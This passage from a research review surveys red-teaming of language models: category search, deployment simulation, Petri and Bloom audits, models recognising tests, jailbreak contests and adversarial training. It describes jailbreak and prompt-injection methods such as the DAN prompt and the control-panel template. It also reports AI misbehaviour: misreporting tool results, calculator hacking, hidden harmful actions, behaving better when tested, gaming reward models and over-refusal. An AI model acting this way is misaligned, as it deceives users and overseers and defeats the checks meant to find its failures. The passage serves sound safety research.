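To keep the search close to real use, the researchers collected 1.4 million public user queries and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe each one by ten attributes. They trained two small models on these descriptions, one to propose categories and one to write realistic queries that fit them. For each rule they tested, they also trained a scoring model on another model's judgments about which of two exchanges broke the rule more badly. A category's score is the average over 16 queries, each answered once by the target model.

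They then tried two search algorithms. One, category-level reinforcement learning, uses the scores as rewards to train the model that proposes categories. The model that writes the queries stays fixed, which keeps the search from drifting into gibberish.

Query-category iteration searches for failures without changing any weights. It keeps the five worst exchanges found so far, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a category based on what the five queries have in common. The program then randomly drops some of the category's attributes, samples new queries from the resulting broader categories and from unrelated ones, and again keeps the five worst exchanges. Over many rounds, this should isolate the attributes that lead to failures.

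The 12 rules came from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. They forbid abusing the user, advocating AI supremacy, endorsing conspiracy theories, seeking power, and supporting illegal acts, unethical acts or cruelty. They also forbid racism, sexism and religious discrimination, as well as claims to have a body or a life history. Rahn and colleagues looked for violations in seven models and compared the algorithms numerically on four of them, with 102,400 queries per search. Three of the results show the pattern:

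| Rule and target model | Best of randomly chosen categories | Reinforcement learning | Query-category iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supremacy, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.9 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Illegal activity, GPT-4.1-Mini | −1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Religious discrimination, Qwen3-30B | −1.3 | 2.2 | 4.1 |

These scores compare exchanges under the same rule and are not failure rates. If two exchanges score a and b, the scoring model predicts that a judge will call the first one worse with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), so an exchange that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance of being judged worse. Both algorithms clearly beat random choice. On Llama, reinforcement learning found a higher-scoring category than iteration did for 11 of the 12 rules, but iteration made faster progress when queries were limited.

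The searches behind these scores could also choose openly malicious requests. For the rule against abuse, the best category that reinforcement learning found for GPT-4.1-Mini had more than ten attributes. Its queries told the model to be rude, with profanity in Spanish, which is much closer to a jailbreak than to an ordinary question. To find failures on innocent queries, the researchers added a filter that gives the lowest possible score to any query that asks too openly for bad behaviour.

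The filtered searches produced the most interesting examples. When asked for a list of prison survival tools, GPT-4.1-Mini included improvised blades and home-made alcohol. Claude Sonnet 4 answered requests for funny names for women's courses with sexist stereotypes. When asked in Chinese for a timeline of technology over the coming centuries, Llama 3.1 8B predicted that AI would rule humanity. Claude Opus 4.1 included insurance fraud among its ideas for "grey market" car businesses, although the term refers to unofficial but legal trade.

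One category of queries asks in Russian for a specific number of Paris's disadvantages, based on the arguments of tourists who have suffered from them. Claude 3.5 Haiku described migrants as a problem in about 29% of its responses to these queries. The rate fell whenever Rahn and colleagues changed one attribute, such as the language or the city, so the trigger is much narrower than "questions about the drawbacks of Paris". They suspect that models learn accidental links of this kind when developers train them on several unrelated datasets.

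Some of the other violations are debatable. Claude Sonnet 4 broke the rule against claiming a life history by recalling a childhood in China, but the user had asked for a chatty essay about the Spring Festival, which many people would expect to be in the first person.

### Replaying past conversations

A category search doesn't show how often users will run into a failure. Deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimates that directly:

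1. The developer samples user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keeps everything that came before each message and discards everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in these responses.
4. Another model grades each response for known kinds, and the share that fails becomes the forecast.
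5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only conversations whose users allowed it, and removed identifying information. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. The tests on releases before GPT-5.4 were retrospective. They made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the outcomes, although they revised the forecasts after the release to include an improvement to the simulation.

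These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, in failures per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post that accompanies the paper, gives a median error factor of 1.5 across the releases. A forecast with that error would predict 15 or 6.7 in 100,000 when the true rate was 10. The paper does not state this median, but the median for its 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts is about 1.47. Fifteen of those forecasts were within a factor of two. The other five were all too low, which is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding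 whether to release a model.

The simulation was also good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use challenging prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Three of the six cases that the challenging prompts got wrong were about extremism, where they showed no change because no model failed the test. When smaller changes were included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

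Simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked surprisingly well. The simulation gave a better forecast in 11 of the 20 GPT-5.4 categories and a worse one in the other nine, and it had no advantage on the overall measure that the researchers had chosen in advance (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most want to predict these large changes, but nobody knows beforehand which categories will have them.

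GPT-5.1 had begun using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, a failure called calculator hacking. No existing category covered this, but the audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. For GPT-5.4, however, the method's forecast for the same behaviour was too low by a factor of 21.

The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. To separate these from changes in what users ask, they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because a developer can improve the copy but can't control what users will ask. Reducing these errors also requires realistic tools in the simulation. For coding agents, another model can imitate the tools' output.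 When that model had access to the original conversation and code, a GPT-5.4 judge could hardly tell simulated work from real work.

The same graders produce the forecast and the later check, so any kind of failure they overlook will be missing from both. The simulation also covers only one response per conversation, and the ChatGPT data excluded business accounts and conversations with file attachments.

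OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so rarer ones require statistical estimation of the tail or a targeted search.

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error factor rose from 1.75 to 2.44. That is still accurate enough for a rough outside check.

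### Petri and Bloom

Replayed conversations can't show how a model would behave in situations that haven't come up yet. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, creates such situations. An auditor model receives a short description of a scenario and plays the user and the tools over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception or cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 of these descriptions. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on how many scenarios give the model a chance to misbehave.

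Bloom measures one behaviour at a time, in depth. In the version described in *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), one model reads a description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out and acts them out with the model being tested. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and Bloom reports the share that scores at least 7. The researchers tested 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and going along with a user's delusions. The best judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts.

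Bloom's percentage applies to the scenarios it generated, not to real traffic. Replacing the model that acts out the scenarios can change the result substantially, even when the target and the scenarios stay the same.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the test conversations and fails in 0.1% of those, but fails in 2% of the ones it takes for real. The measured failure rate is

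0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%

while users, whose conversations it takes for real, would see about 2%. The bias could also go the other way if a model treats an obviously staged scenario as a game and plays along.

Standard tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It seemed to rely largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

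A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment in 27% of conversations designed to reveal scheming. It never did so in the ordinary coding tests, although the classifier had recognised nearly all of those as tests too. It mentioned being tested for alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

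A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could detect from the activations of every model studied whether the model was being tested, and that what a model represented internally could differ from what it wrote. A developer who removes only the tests that a model comments on may therefore keep others that it has recognised.

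Making tests more realistic should reduce the bias. Anthropic rewrote Petri's scenarios and added a filter for implausible behaviour by the auditor. Together, these changes cut Claude models' remarks about being tested by a median of 47%. Most models misbehaved about as often as before. Some took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but the transcripts suggest that they had not noticed the opportunity because the new scenarios hid it among routine material.

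In a later experiment on reward hacking, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. A judge comparing each audit with a real conversation then mistook the audit for the real one 33% of the time, up from 5%, and the models cheated about as often as before. These results suggest that the models' ability to recognize audits did not greatly distort those tests. Some distortion is still possible because the audits were easier to spot than perfect imitations, which the judge would mistake for real conversations 50% of the time. Meridian Labs, which now maintains Petri, has gone further with an add-on called Dish that runs audits inside the software a coding agent uses in practice.

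### Existence, trigger and frequency

Beyond proving that a failure exists, a tester may want to know its trigger, which requires varying the prompt, and its frequency, which requires a sample that resembles real use. The methods differ in how much of this they provide:

| Method | Existence | Trigger | Frequency in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for single prompts | Yes | One exact prompt | No |
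| Abstractive red-teaming | Yes | A kind of query | Only the rate within that kind |
| Deployment simulation | Yes, if the failure is common enough | Only after further analysis of the failing conversations | Yes, for traffic like the sample |
| Petri | Yes, in a simulated setting | A scenario | No |
| Bloom | Yes, in a simulated setting | A group of related scenarios | Only the rate within those scenarios |

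A developer could combine two of these methods to estimate the rate of failures that are too rare for deployment simulation alone. If one real query in a million fitted the Paris category and the 29% failure rate held for those queries, the category would cause one failure in about 3.4 million responses. That is far below deployment simulation's limit of one in 200,000, but the developer could count the real queries that fit the category without observing a single failure. The estimate would cover only this trigger, and it would be wrong if real queries differed much from the generated ones.

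## What human testers find

Within two months of ChatGPT's release, people were attacking chatbots with role play, ciphers and fictional settings, and many automated attackers still rework these methods. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of the people attacking chatbots in December 2022 and January 2023 for *Summon a Demon and Bind It*. The interviewees ranged from professors and security testers to an artist and a worker at a cannabis farm, and most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun.

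### How people search

Human testers can use a refusal to work out what to try next. Suppose a shop's chatbot has been told to keep a discount code secret. A tester asks for the code, is refused and guesses that the word "code" triggered the refusal. The tester then asks the same question without that word. If the chatbot refuses again, the guess was probably wrong, and the tester might ask for a poem about this week's offers instead. If the poem contains the code, the tester has learned that the chatbot protects the code less well in creative writing, and can try the same idea on other chatbots.

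Unlike a human tester, best-of-N jailbreaking doesn't use refusals to choose the next prompt, and it would never turn the request into a poem. A person can reach a very different prompt in a few tries, but may draw the wrong lesson from them, since chance alone may explain why one prompt was refused and another succeeded.

Few of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed worked as methodically as the tester in this example. One described looking for faults in each response and working backwards to a clearer prompt. Another described an hour or two of trial and error in a kind of trance. A third compared the work to alchemy, in which you mix things without knowing why they react. The researchers conclude that people explore and test hypotheses at the same time, relying heavily on intuition.

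The most systematic approach was a grid with 10 to 20 styles of attack along one side and attributes such as race, gender and age along the other. Filling in the cells shows whether a failure depends on the style or on the group of people. Other testers started with a harmless request and asked for slightly more at each turn. Testers also searched at random by regenerating a response, raising the temperature or starting a new conversation.

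Lessons spread quickly through group chats and screenshots on social media. Most interviewees kept no structured record of their prompts and results, though many thought they should. Developers also kept updating the models, so a prompt that worked one day could fail the next.

### Crowdworkers in 2022

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 American crowdworkers to attack Anthropic's models. The workers made 38,961 attacks, about eight times as many as in the closest earlier public dataset. Each attack was a short conversation in which the worker tried to make the assistant behave badly, without being given a definition of harm. After every turn, the worker saw two responses and chose the more harmful one. Showing two responses doubled the chance of catching a failure, and the workers' choices provided data for training a model to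 score harmlessness. At the end of each conversation, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

The researchers compared four kinds of model, each in three sizes: 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The first was a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt, and the second had 14 examples of good behaviour. The third generated 16 responses and showed the worker only the two that the scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained through reinforcement learning to produce responses that the scoring model rated highly.

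Larger reinforcement-learning models were harder to break according to the scoring model's ratings, while size made little difference to the other models. This result needs some caution, because the reinforcement-learning models had trained to maximise the same score, and the workers' ratings showed no clear effect of size. The 14 examples hardly helped, although they had worked well on fixed test prompts. Choosing from 16 responses gave the best protection, but often because the chosen response dodged the question.

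People also disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. Three reviewers reread each of 1,000 conversations and rated it on the scale the original worker had used. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.32 for the full scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. Among the reviewers alone, kappa for success or failure was 0.55.

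About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Some reused the same template, which let them complete more paid tasks. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on Python. The workers' data also lacked a kind of role-play attack that Anthropic's staff had found.

### Shared prompts and a game

After ChatGPT came out, people could copy attacks that others had shared instead of inventing their own. One famous prompt told ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character without restrictions. *Do Anything Now* (2023) studies the jailbreak prompts that people share online. Inie and colleagues describe another study, in which 78 prompts from a single website consistently got round ChatGPT's restrictions in 40 use cases. Shared collections favour prompts that worked, so we can learn little from them about how many attempts failed.

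Beginners can also work out attacks. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied 92 people and found that novices came up with strategies similar to known ones, such as saying that they wanted fake news in order to protect the public from it. Some asked a language model to write the jailbreak for them.

*Tensor Trust* (2023) turned prompt injection into an online game. Players write a defence prompt that should make GPT-3.5 Turbo grant access only to someone with the right code. Other players, who can see neither the defence nor the code, try to get in. A simple text comparison decides whether they succeed, so nobody has to judge how harmful a response is. Many of the attacks also worked on other models, and the players' strategies made it easier to attack real applications.

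### Two large competitions

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has since run much larger contests with prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one from March and April 2025. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe another from late 2025 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026).

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
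|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1,800,000 | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the spring contest, each scenario gave an agent a job, simulated tools and rules to follow. One agent was a medical clerk, and the attacker's goal was to see another patient's records. Attackers could chat with the agent or plant instructions in data it would read. Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and chat in 5.7%. The two kinds of attack had different mixes of goals, but planted instructions succeeded more often in all three goal categories that included both.

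Every model failed repeatedly, and on every kind of behaviour the organisers tested. The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that were not in the contest. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models broke them in nearly every scenario.

The late-2025 contest covered only indirect injections. In most scenarios, contestants had the harder goal of making the agent carry out a harmful action without revealing it in its final answer, which is usually all the user sees. For example, an email assistant might mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of its summary.

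The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus, at least one attack worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini at least one worked in all 37. Testers kept succeeding against every model at a fairly steady rate until the end, so they had not run out of attacks that worked. Some of these successes came from adapting an attack from one model to another.

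A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attacks. Scores on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with the attack success rate (r = −0.31, p = 0.3), and results from the spring contest were similar. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more.

They also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. The spring contest and Ball and colleagues' experiments with gibberish suffixes showed the same asymmetry. One attack that breaks a strong model may therefore be more useful to a developer than dozens that break weak ones.

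The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person wrote 63 of the successful attacks from a single template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. With minor changes, the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

These success rates don't measure how often real attacks would succeed. Participants could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action to cause. The organisers had also asked providers to switch off their separate safety filters. But participants got only one turn per attack, while a real attacker might have several.

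### Experts, institutes and bounties

Developers also recruit testers for their specialist knowledge. Ganguli and colleagues saw the need for this when crowdworkers asked a model for instructions on making weapons or drugs, because the workers might not have been able to tell a usable answer from nonsense.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods. It finds no standard format for the exercises. Testers range from crowdworkers to licensed professionals and security specialists. Some get a chat window to a text-only model, and others get programming access to a working agent. They have between thirty minutes and two weeks. Some organisers publish their full instructions, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and others say only that red teaming took place.

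A strict protocol makes the results easier to interpret. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), each tester had at most 30 minutes per request and no information from other testers. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch. Another person then checked each claimed success, and a rejection led to one more independent attempt. GPT-4o made a final check. The checks guard against false positives, but isolating the testers stops them from learning from each other, as real attackers do.

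Government institutes have helped to run the public contests. In the spring 2025 contest, an automatic judge scored the attacks, and experts from the UK and US institutes ruled on appeals that needed a closer look. In the later contest, both institutes commented on the scenarios and scoring and received all the data. Each developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. The organisers published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models.

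HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs that pay outsiders to report flaws, held a ten-day contest with the training company Hack The Box in September 2025. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) report in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* that 217 people attempted the contest's 11 challenges. About 98% of them solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last, which had several layers of defence. Some of the others may have run out of time or interest, so the gap probably overstates how well the extra layers worked.

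Such testing has since become more regular. The developer Reflection lists six rounds of Gray Swan's indirect-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026 in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for injections that work on agents in the software customers use. The bounty should show real risk more accurately than tests with simulated tools.

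### What people still add

Programs have an advantage when the goal is fixed and success is easy to check. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges. When users automated at least some of their attempts on a challenge, they solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand. Successful manual attacks, however, were often about five times as fast as automated ones, particularly on challenges that needed creative reasoning.

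The users who wrote programs may also have been more skilled or more determined. The researchers counted any session with over 1,000 requests as automated, so persistence is hard to separate from automation. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives two more reasons to distrust comparisons between people and programs. Averaging the results of everyone in an open contest hides the skill of the best people, and a program can make each attempt far more easily than a person can.

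Still, automated attackers have become very strong. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's attacker finds more working attacks than people did in the late-2025 scenarios. But people designed those scenarios, deciding what the agent was doing, where an attacker could plant text and what would count as harm. Models can invent scenarios too, as in Bloom, but someone still has to describe the behaviour to look for.

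Commercial tools also leave large gaps. *GreyZone* (2026) tested four automated red-teaming services on 46 attack scenarios in ten applications, and together they covered only 18. No human testers took part, so it isn't clear that people would have covered more.

People have often been the first to find a new class of attack. Forged reasoning, which GPT-Red now uses, was already a common tactic in the spring 2025 contest. This doesn't prove that people will keep finding new classes before programs do.

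Human judgement about harm is harder to replace. Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed thought offensive language got too much attention. A chatbot that is rude to someone who spent twenty turns provoking it does little harm, but the same words do hurt someone if a user tricks the bot into posting them about a stranger. Somebody has to make that distinction before a judge model can apply it. One person's opinion isn't enough, because the reviewers in Ganguli and colleagues' study often disagreed.

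### What human testing costs

Contests are a fairly cheap way to find attacks. The prize money came to about $2.80 per successful attack in the spring contest and $4.60 in the later one, not counting the organisers' work, the cost of running the models and the unpaid hours. Even without those costs, the contests were far more expensive per success than best-of-N jailbreaking was on GPT-4o, though GPT-4o was an older model and the task was easier.

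Coverage is a more serious problem, because people look for what they are instructed and rewarded to find. To test how much the instructions matter, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions for human testers and rewrote them to name different harms in more or less detail. They gave the 45 versions to an attacker model, which made 22,500 attacks on five open models. More attacks succeeded when the instructions included examples, and fewer when they explicitly defined harm. Naming either a broad area of harm or one very specific harm worked better than naming something in between. People may respond differently from a model, but a developer who sees no failures of some kind should first check whether anyone was asked to look for them.

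Human testers' results are also hard to reproduce. In the late-2025 contest, many successful attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model. If the testers kept poor notes and the organisers didn't publish the instructions, nobody else can repeat the exercise.

The work can also harm the people who do it. Testers have to imagine terrible things and then read the model's answers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares this to content moderation, where long exposure to disturbing material can cause lasting psychological symptoms, but notes that there was little research on red-teamers. The workers in Ganguli and colleagues' study mostly enjoyed the task and reported few negative emotions, but they could choose topics they felt comfortable with, and reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it. A specialist whose job is to test for child abuse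 or terrorism has much less choice. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) suggests adapting protections used by actors, therapists, conflict photographers and others whose work brings similar strain.

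## Turning failures into training data

After finding a failure, a developer still has to decide what the model should learn from the prompt that caused it. A careless decision can leave the failure in place or create a new one.

### One failure, step by step

A harmless example is the cookery assistant that replies in French to a question about eggs because the user has pasted French verse below it. Suppose its developers want it to reply in English unless the user asks for another language. The numbers in this example are invented.

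The developers first confirm the failure. A single French reply could be a fluke, so they send the prompt 50 times at the settings their customers use, and 45 of the replies are in French.

They then look for the general pattern by changing one thing at a time. German verse produces German replies and a French news article produces French ones, so the problem isn't specific to French or to poetry. Two lines of verse have no effect, and neither does a long poem placed above the question. The assistant seems to copy the language of any long text that comes after the question. If the developers trained it only on the original prompt, it might learn a much narrower rule that applies only to eggs and French poems.

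A language model writes 600 variants with different cooking questions, languages and kinds of text, and the developers keep the 400 that make the assistant fail at least sometimes. For testing, they set aside all the variants in Portuguese and all those with pasted emails. A random split would put near-copies of the training prompts in the test set, making it a poor measure of how the assistant handles new prompts.

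Each training prompt needs either a desired response or a way to score responses. Here a good response answers the cooking question in English. Telling the user to remove the pasted text would also avoid French, but it would not help them.

The developers also add harmless lookalikes, prompts that resemble the failures but call for the behaviour that the training discourages. For example, a user might paste a French recipe and ask for a shorter version in French. Without such examples, the assistant could learn never to write in French.

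After training, the developers count the replies in the wrong language:

| Test prompts | Before training | Trained without lookalikes | Trained with lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New variants of the kinds used in training | 80% | 1% | 2% |
| Held-out variants (Portuguese, emails) | 78% | 9% | 10% |
| New lookalikes | 1% | 40% | 3% |

The lookalikes barely weakened the fix, and they kept the assistant useful to people who want French. The 10% failure rate on held-out variants suggests that the developers haven't fully understood the pattern. They would look for what the prompts that still fail have in common, then repeat the process with a fresh held-out set.

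### Examples, preferences and scores

The simplest way to train on these prompts is supervised learning. Someone writes a good English answer to each one, and training raises the probability that the model gives that answer. This is stable and easy to run, but it needs a written answer for every prompt, and the model gets no feedback on its own wrong answers.

A preference pair puts a good answer next to a bad one. Direct preference optimization, the method that Li and colleagues used to train their attackers, minimises

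−log σ(β × [log(π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x))])

Here y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the rejected one, π is the model being trained and π₀ is a fixed copy of it from before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how close the model should stay to the copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the English answer and halves that of the French one, the bracket becomes log 4. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

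For some tasks, a program can generate both answers. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) starts with two instructions for processing a text, runs a short program for each, and uses the two outputs as the pair of answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. People don't have to write example answers, but training also teaches the model the grader's mistakes. The model learns nothing when all its answers get the same score, just as an attacker learns nothing when all its prompts fail. An attack is therefore useful for training only if it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

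*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared some of these signals while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to resist jailbreaks, with a language model as judge. Before training, jailbreaks from one fixed test set succeeded 69.6% of the time. The rate fell to 8.5% when the judge saw two responses side by side and picked the better one, and to 30.8% when it scored each response separately and the higher score won. Reinforcement learning on the scores themselves reduced it to 22.3%.

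The researchers suspect that separate scores are easier to exploit, but they don't claim that preference pairs always work better, and they think better tuning might help reinforcement learning. A judge model's scores are also a particularly weak basis for reinforcement learning. That disadvantage largely disappears when a program can check the answer, such as which language a reply is in.

### Training against the worst case

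A fixed list of failures goes out of date as soon as the model has learned it. Adversarial training instead looks for new failures as the model changes. Its objective is

min over θ of E[ max over a of L(θ, a(x)) ]

where x is a request, a is any alteration the attacker may make to it, θ is the model's weights and L is a loss that is high when the model responds badly. The attacker chooses the most damaging alteration for the current model, which is the inner maximum. The developer then adjusts the weights to make even that alteration do little damage, on average over the requests.

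Developers can't solve this exactly, because nobody can search 10¹⁰⁰ strings. The attacks that a program finds do at most as much damage as the worst one, so developers who train against them are minimising a lower bound on the worst-case damage. A low value for the exact solution would show that hardly any permitted attack works, but a low training loss may mean either that the model has become robust or only that the program has stopped finding the attacks that remain.

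Computing time also limits the search. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the collection of harmful requests, reports that GCG needs about 20 minutes on one graphics processor to build a single suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's training run used eight suffixes in each of 500 updates. Building all 4,000 from scratch would have taken over 1,300 hours on one such processor.

The run took 128 instead, because the method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 test cases and improves them gradually. Each update runs five rounds of GCG on eight cases from the pool, then changes the model's weights. One part of the loss makes the agreeable opening less likely, another makes a fixed refusal more likely, and a third preserves ordinary conversation. Every 50 updates, the program resets a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied.

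GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2 helped against every attack in the study, but less against those that didn't resemble GCG, such as PAIR and Tree of Attacks, which rewrite the request in readable language. The model scored 6.0 on a test of conversation, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without this training.

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) had already used a language model as the attacker. It started from about 1,700 handwritten adversarial prompts and a 65-billion-parameter model with little safety training. In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts similar to those that had worked before, and the target answered them. Two reward models scored each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.

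The attacker trained on prompts that had drawn unsafe answers. The target trained on its own answers that scored well on both measures, so it learned mostly from attacks it had already handled well. To get enough good answers in the first round, the researchers put a safety reminder before the prompts. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each prompt.

| Share of unsafe answers | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
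|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out handwritten prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| The attacker's newest prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

In round 2, the attacker kept pace as the target became safer, but by round 4 it was falling behind. The researchers stopped because so few attacks worked that they could hardly collect data for another round. They suggest that further progress would need other kinds of attack or human testers.

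The reward model that selected the training data also produced these figures. On the handwritten prompts it measured an 85% fall in unsafe answers, while human raters found a fall of 54%, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The trained model did become safer, but it had also partly learned to write answers that the reward model rated as safer than human raters did.

### Over-refusal

Training on attacks can teach a model to refuse anything that looks like an attack. This over-refusal does more harm than you would expect from test scores, because harmful requests are a small part of most traffic. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a fix raises refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 3%. For every 1,000 requests, the model then refuses about 20 more harmless ones and stops at most one more harmful one.

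In the worst cases, a model can reach a near-perfect safety score while becoming almost useless for a whole class of questions. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a published defence called LLM-LAT on Llama 3.1 8B. The defence stopped nearly all harmful answers, but the model went from answering 92.4% of one set of harmless questions with alarming wording to answering 0.4%.

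The usual remedy is to train on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) produced a large public collection of them. The researchers had GPT-4 pick out the tactics in about 17,000 harmful prompts from real chatbot conversations. It found roughly 105,000 instances, which they grouped into 5,700 distinct tactics. Language models then combined these tactics into new prompts. The resulting dataset has 262,000 prompts with responses, including plain harmful requests, plain harmless requests that resemble them, and disguised versions of both.

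The disguised harmless requests matter because without them a model could learn to treat role play or elaborate framing as a warning sign in itself. In the experiments, models needed all four types to be safe without refusing too much. Training on only plain or only disguised requests helped somewhat with the other kind, but the mixture worked best.

### Conflicts that a program can grade

A model trained against prompt injection can make the corresponding mistake of ignoring legitimate instructions. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. Its current form puts system instructions first, followed by those from the developer, the user and tool outputs.

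Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule by starting with the set B of all possible responses and going through the sources in order of rank. If C is the set of responses that the next source's instructions allow, then

B becomes B ∩ C if the two sets have any response in common; otherwise B stays the same

Suppose the system prompt requires lower-case letters. If the user asks for a short answer, the model should give one in lower case. If the user asks for capitals, no response can satisfy both instructions, and the model should ignore the request for capitals.

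Guo and colleagues built a training set of conflicts between higher-ranking and lower-ranking instructions. The tasks are easy apart from the conflict, so a failure mostly reflects how the model prioritizes instructions rather than how capable it is. A short Python program grades each response using only the higher-ranking instruction, so the grade stays valid whatever the attacker writes. This grading method excludes jailbreaks, because no simple program can decide whether an answer is harmful.

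During training, an attacker model without safety training fills in the lower-ranking message. It gets a limited number of tries against the current version of the defender. After each try, it receives the grader's verdict and revises the message. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks become harder to resist because they have to beat an increasingly strong defender.

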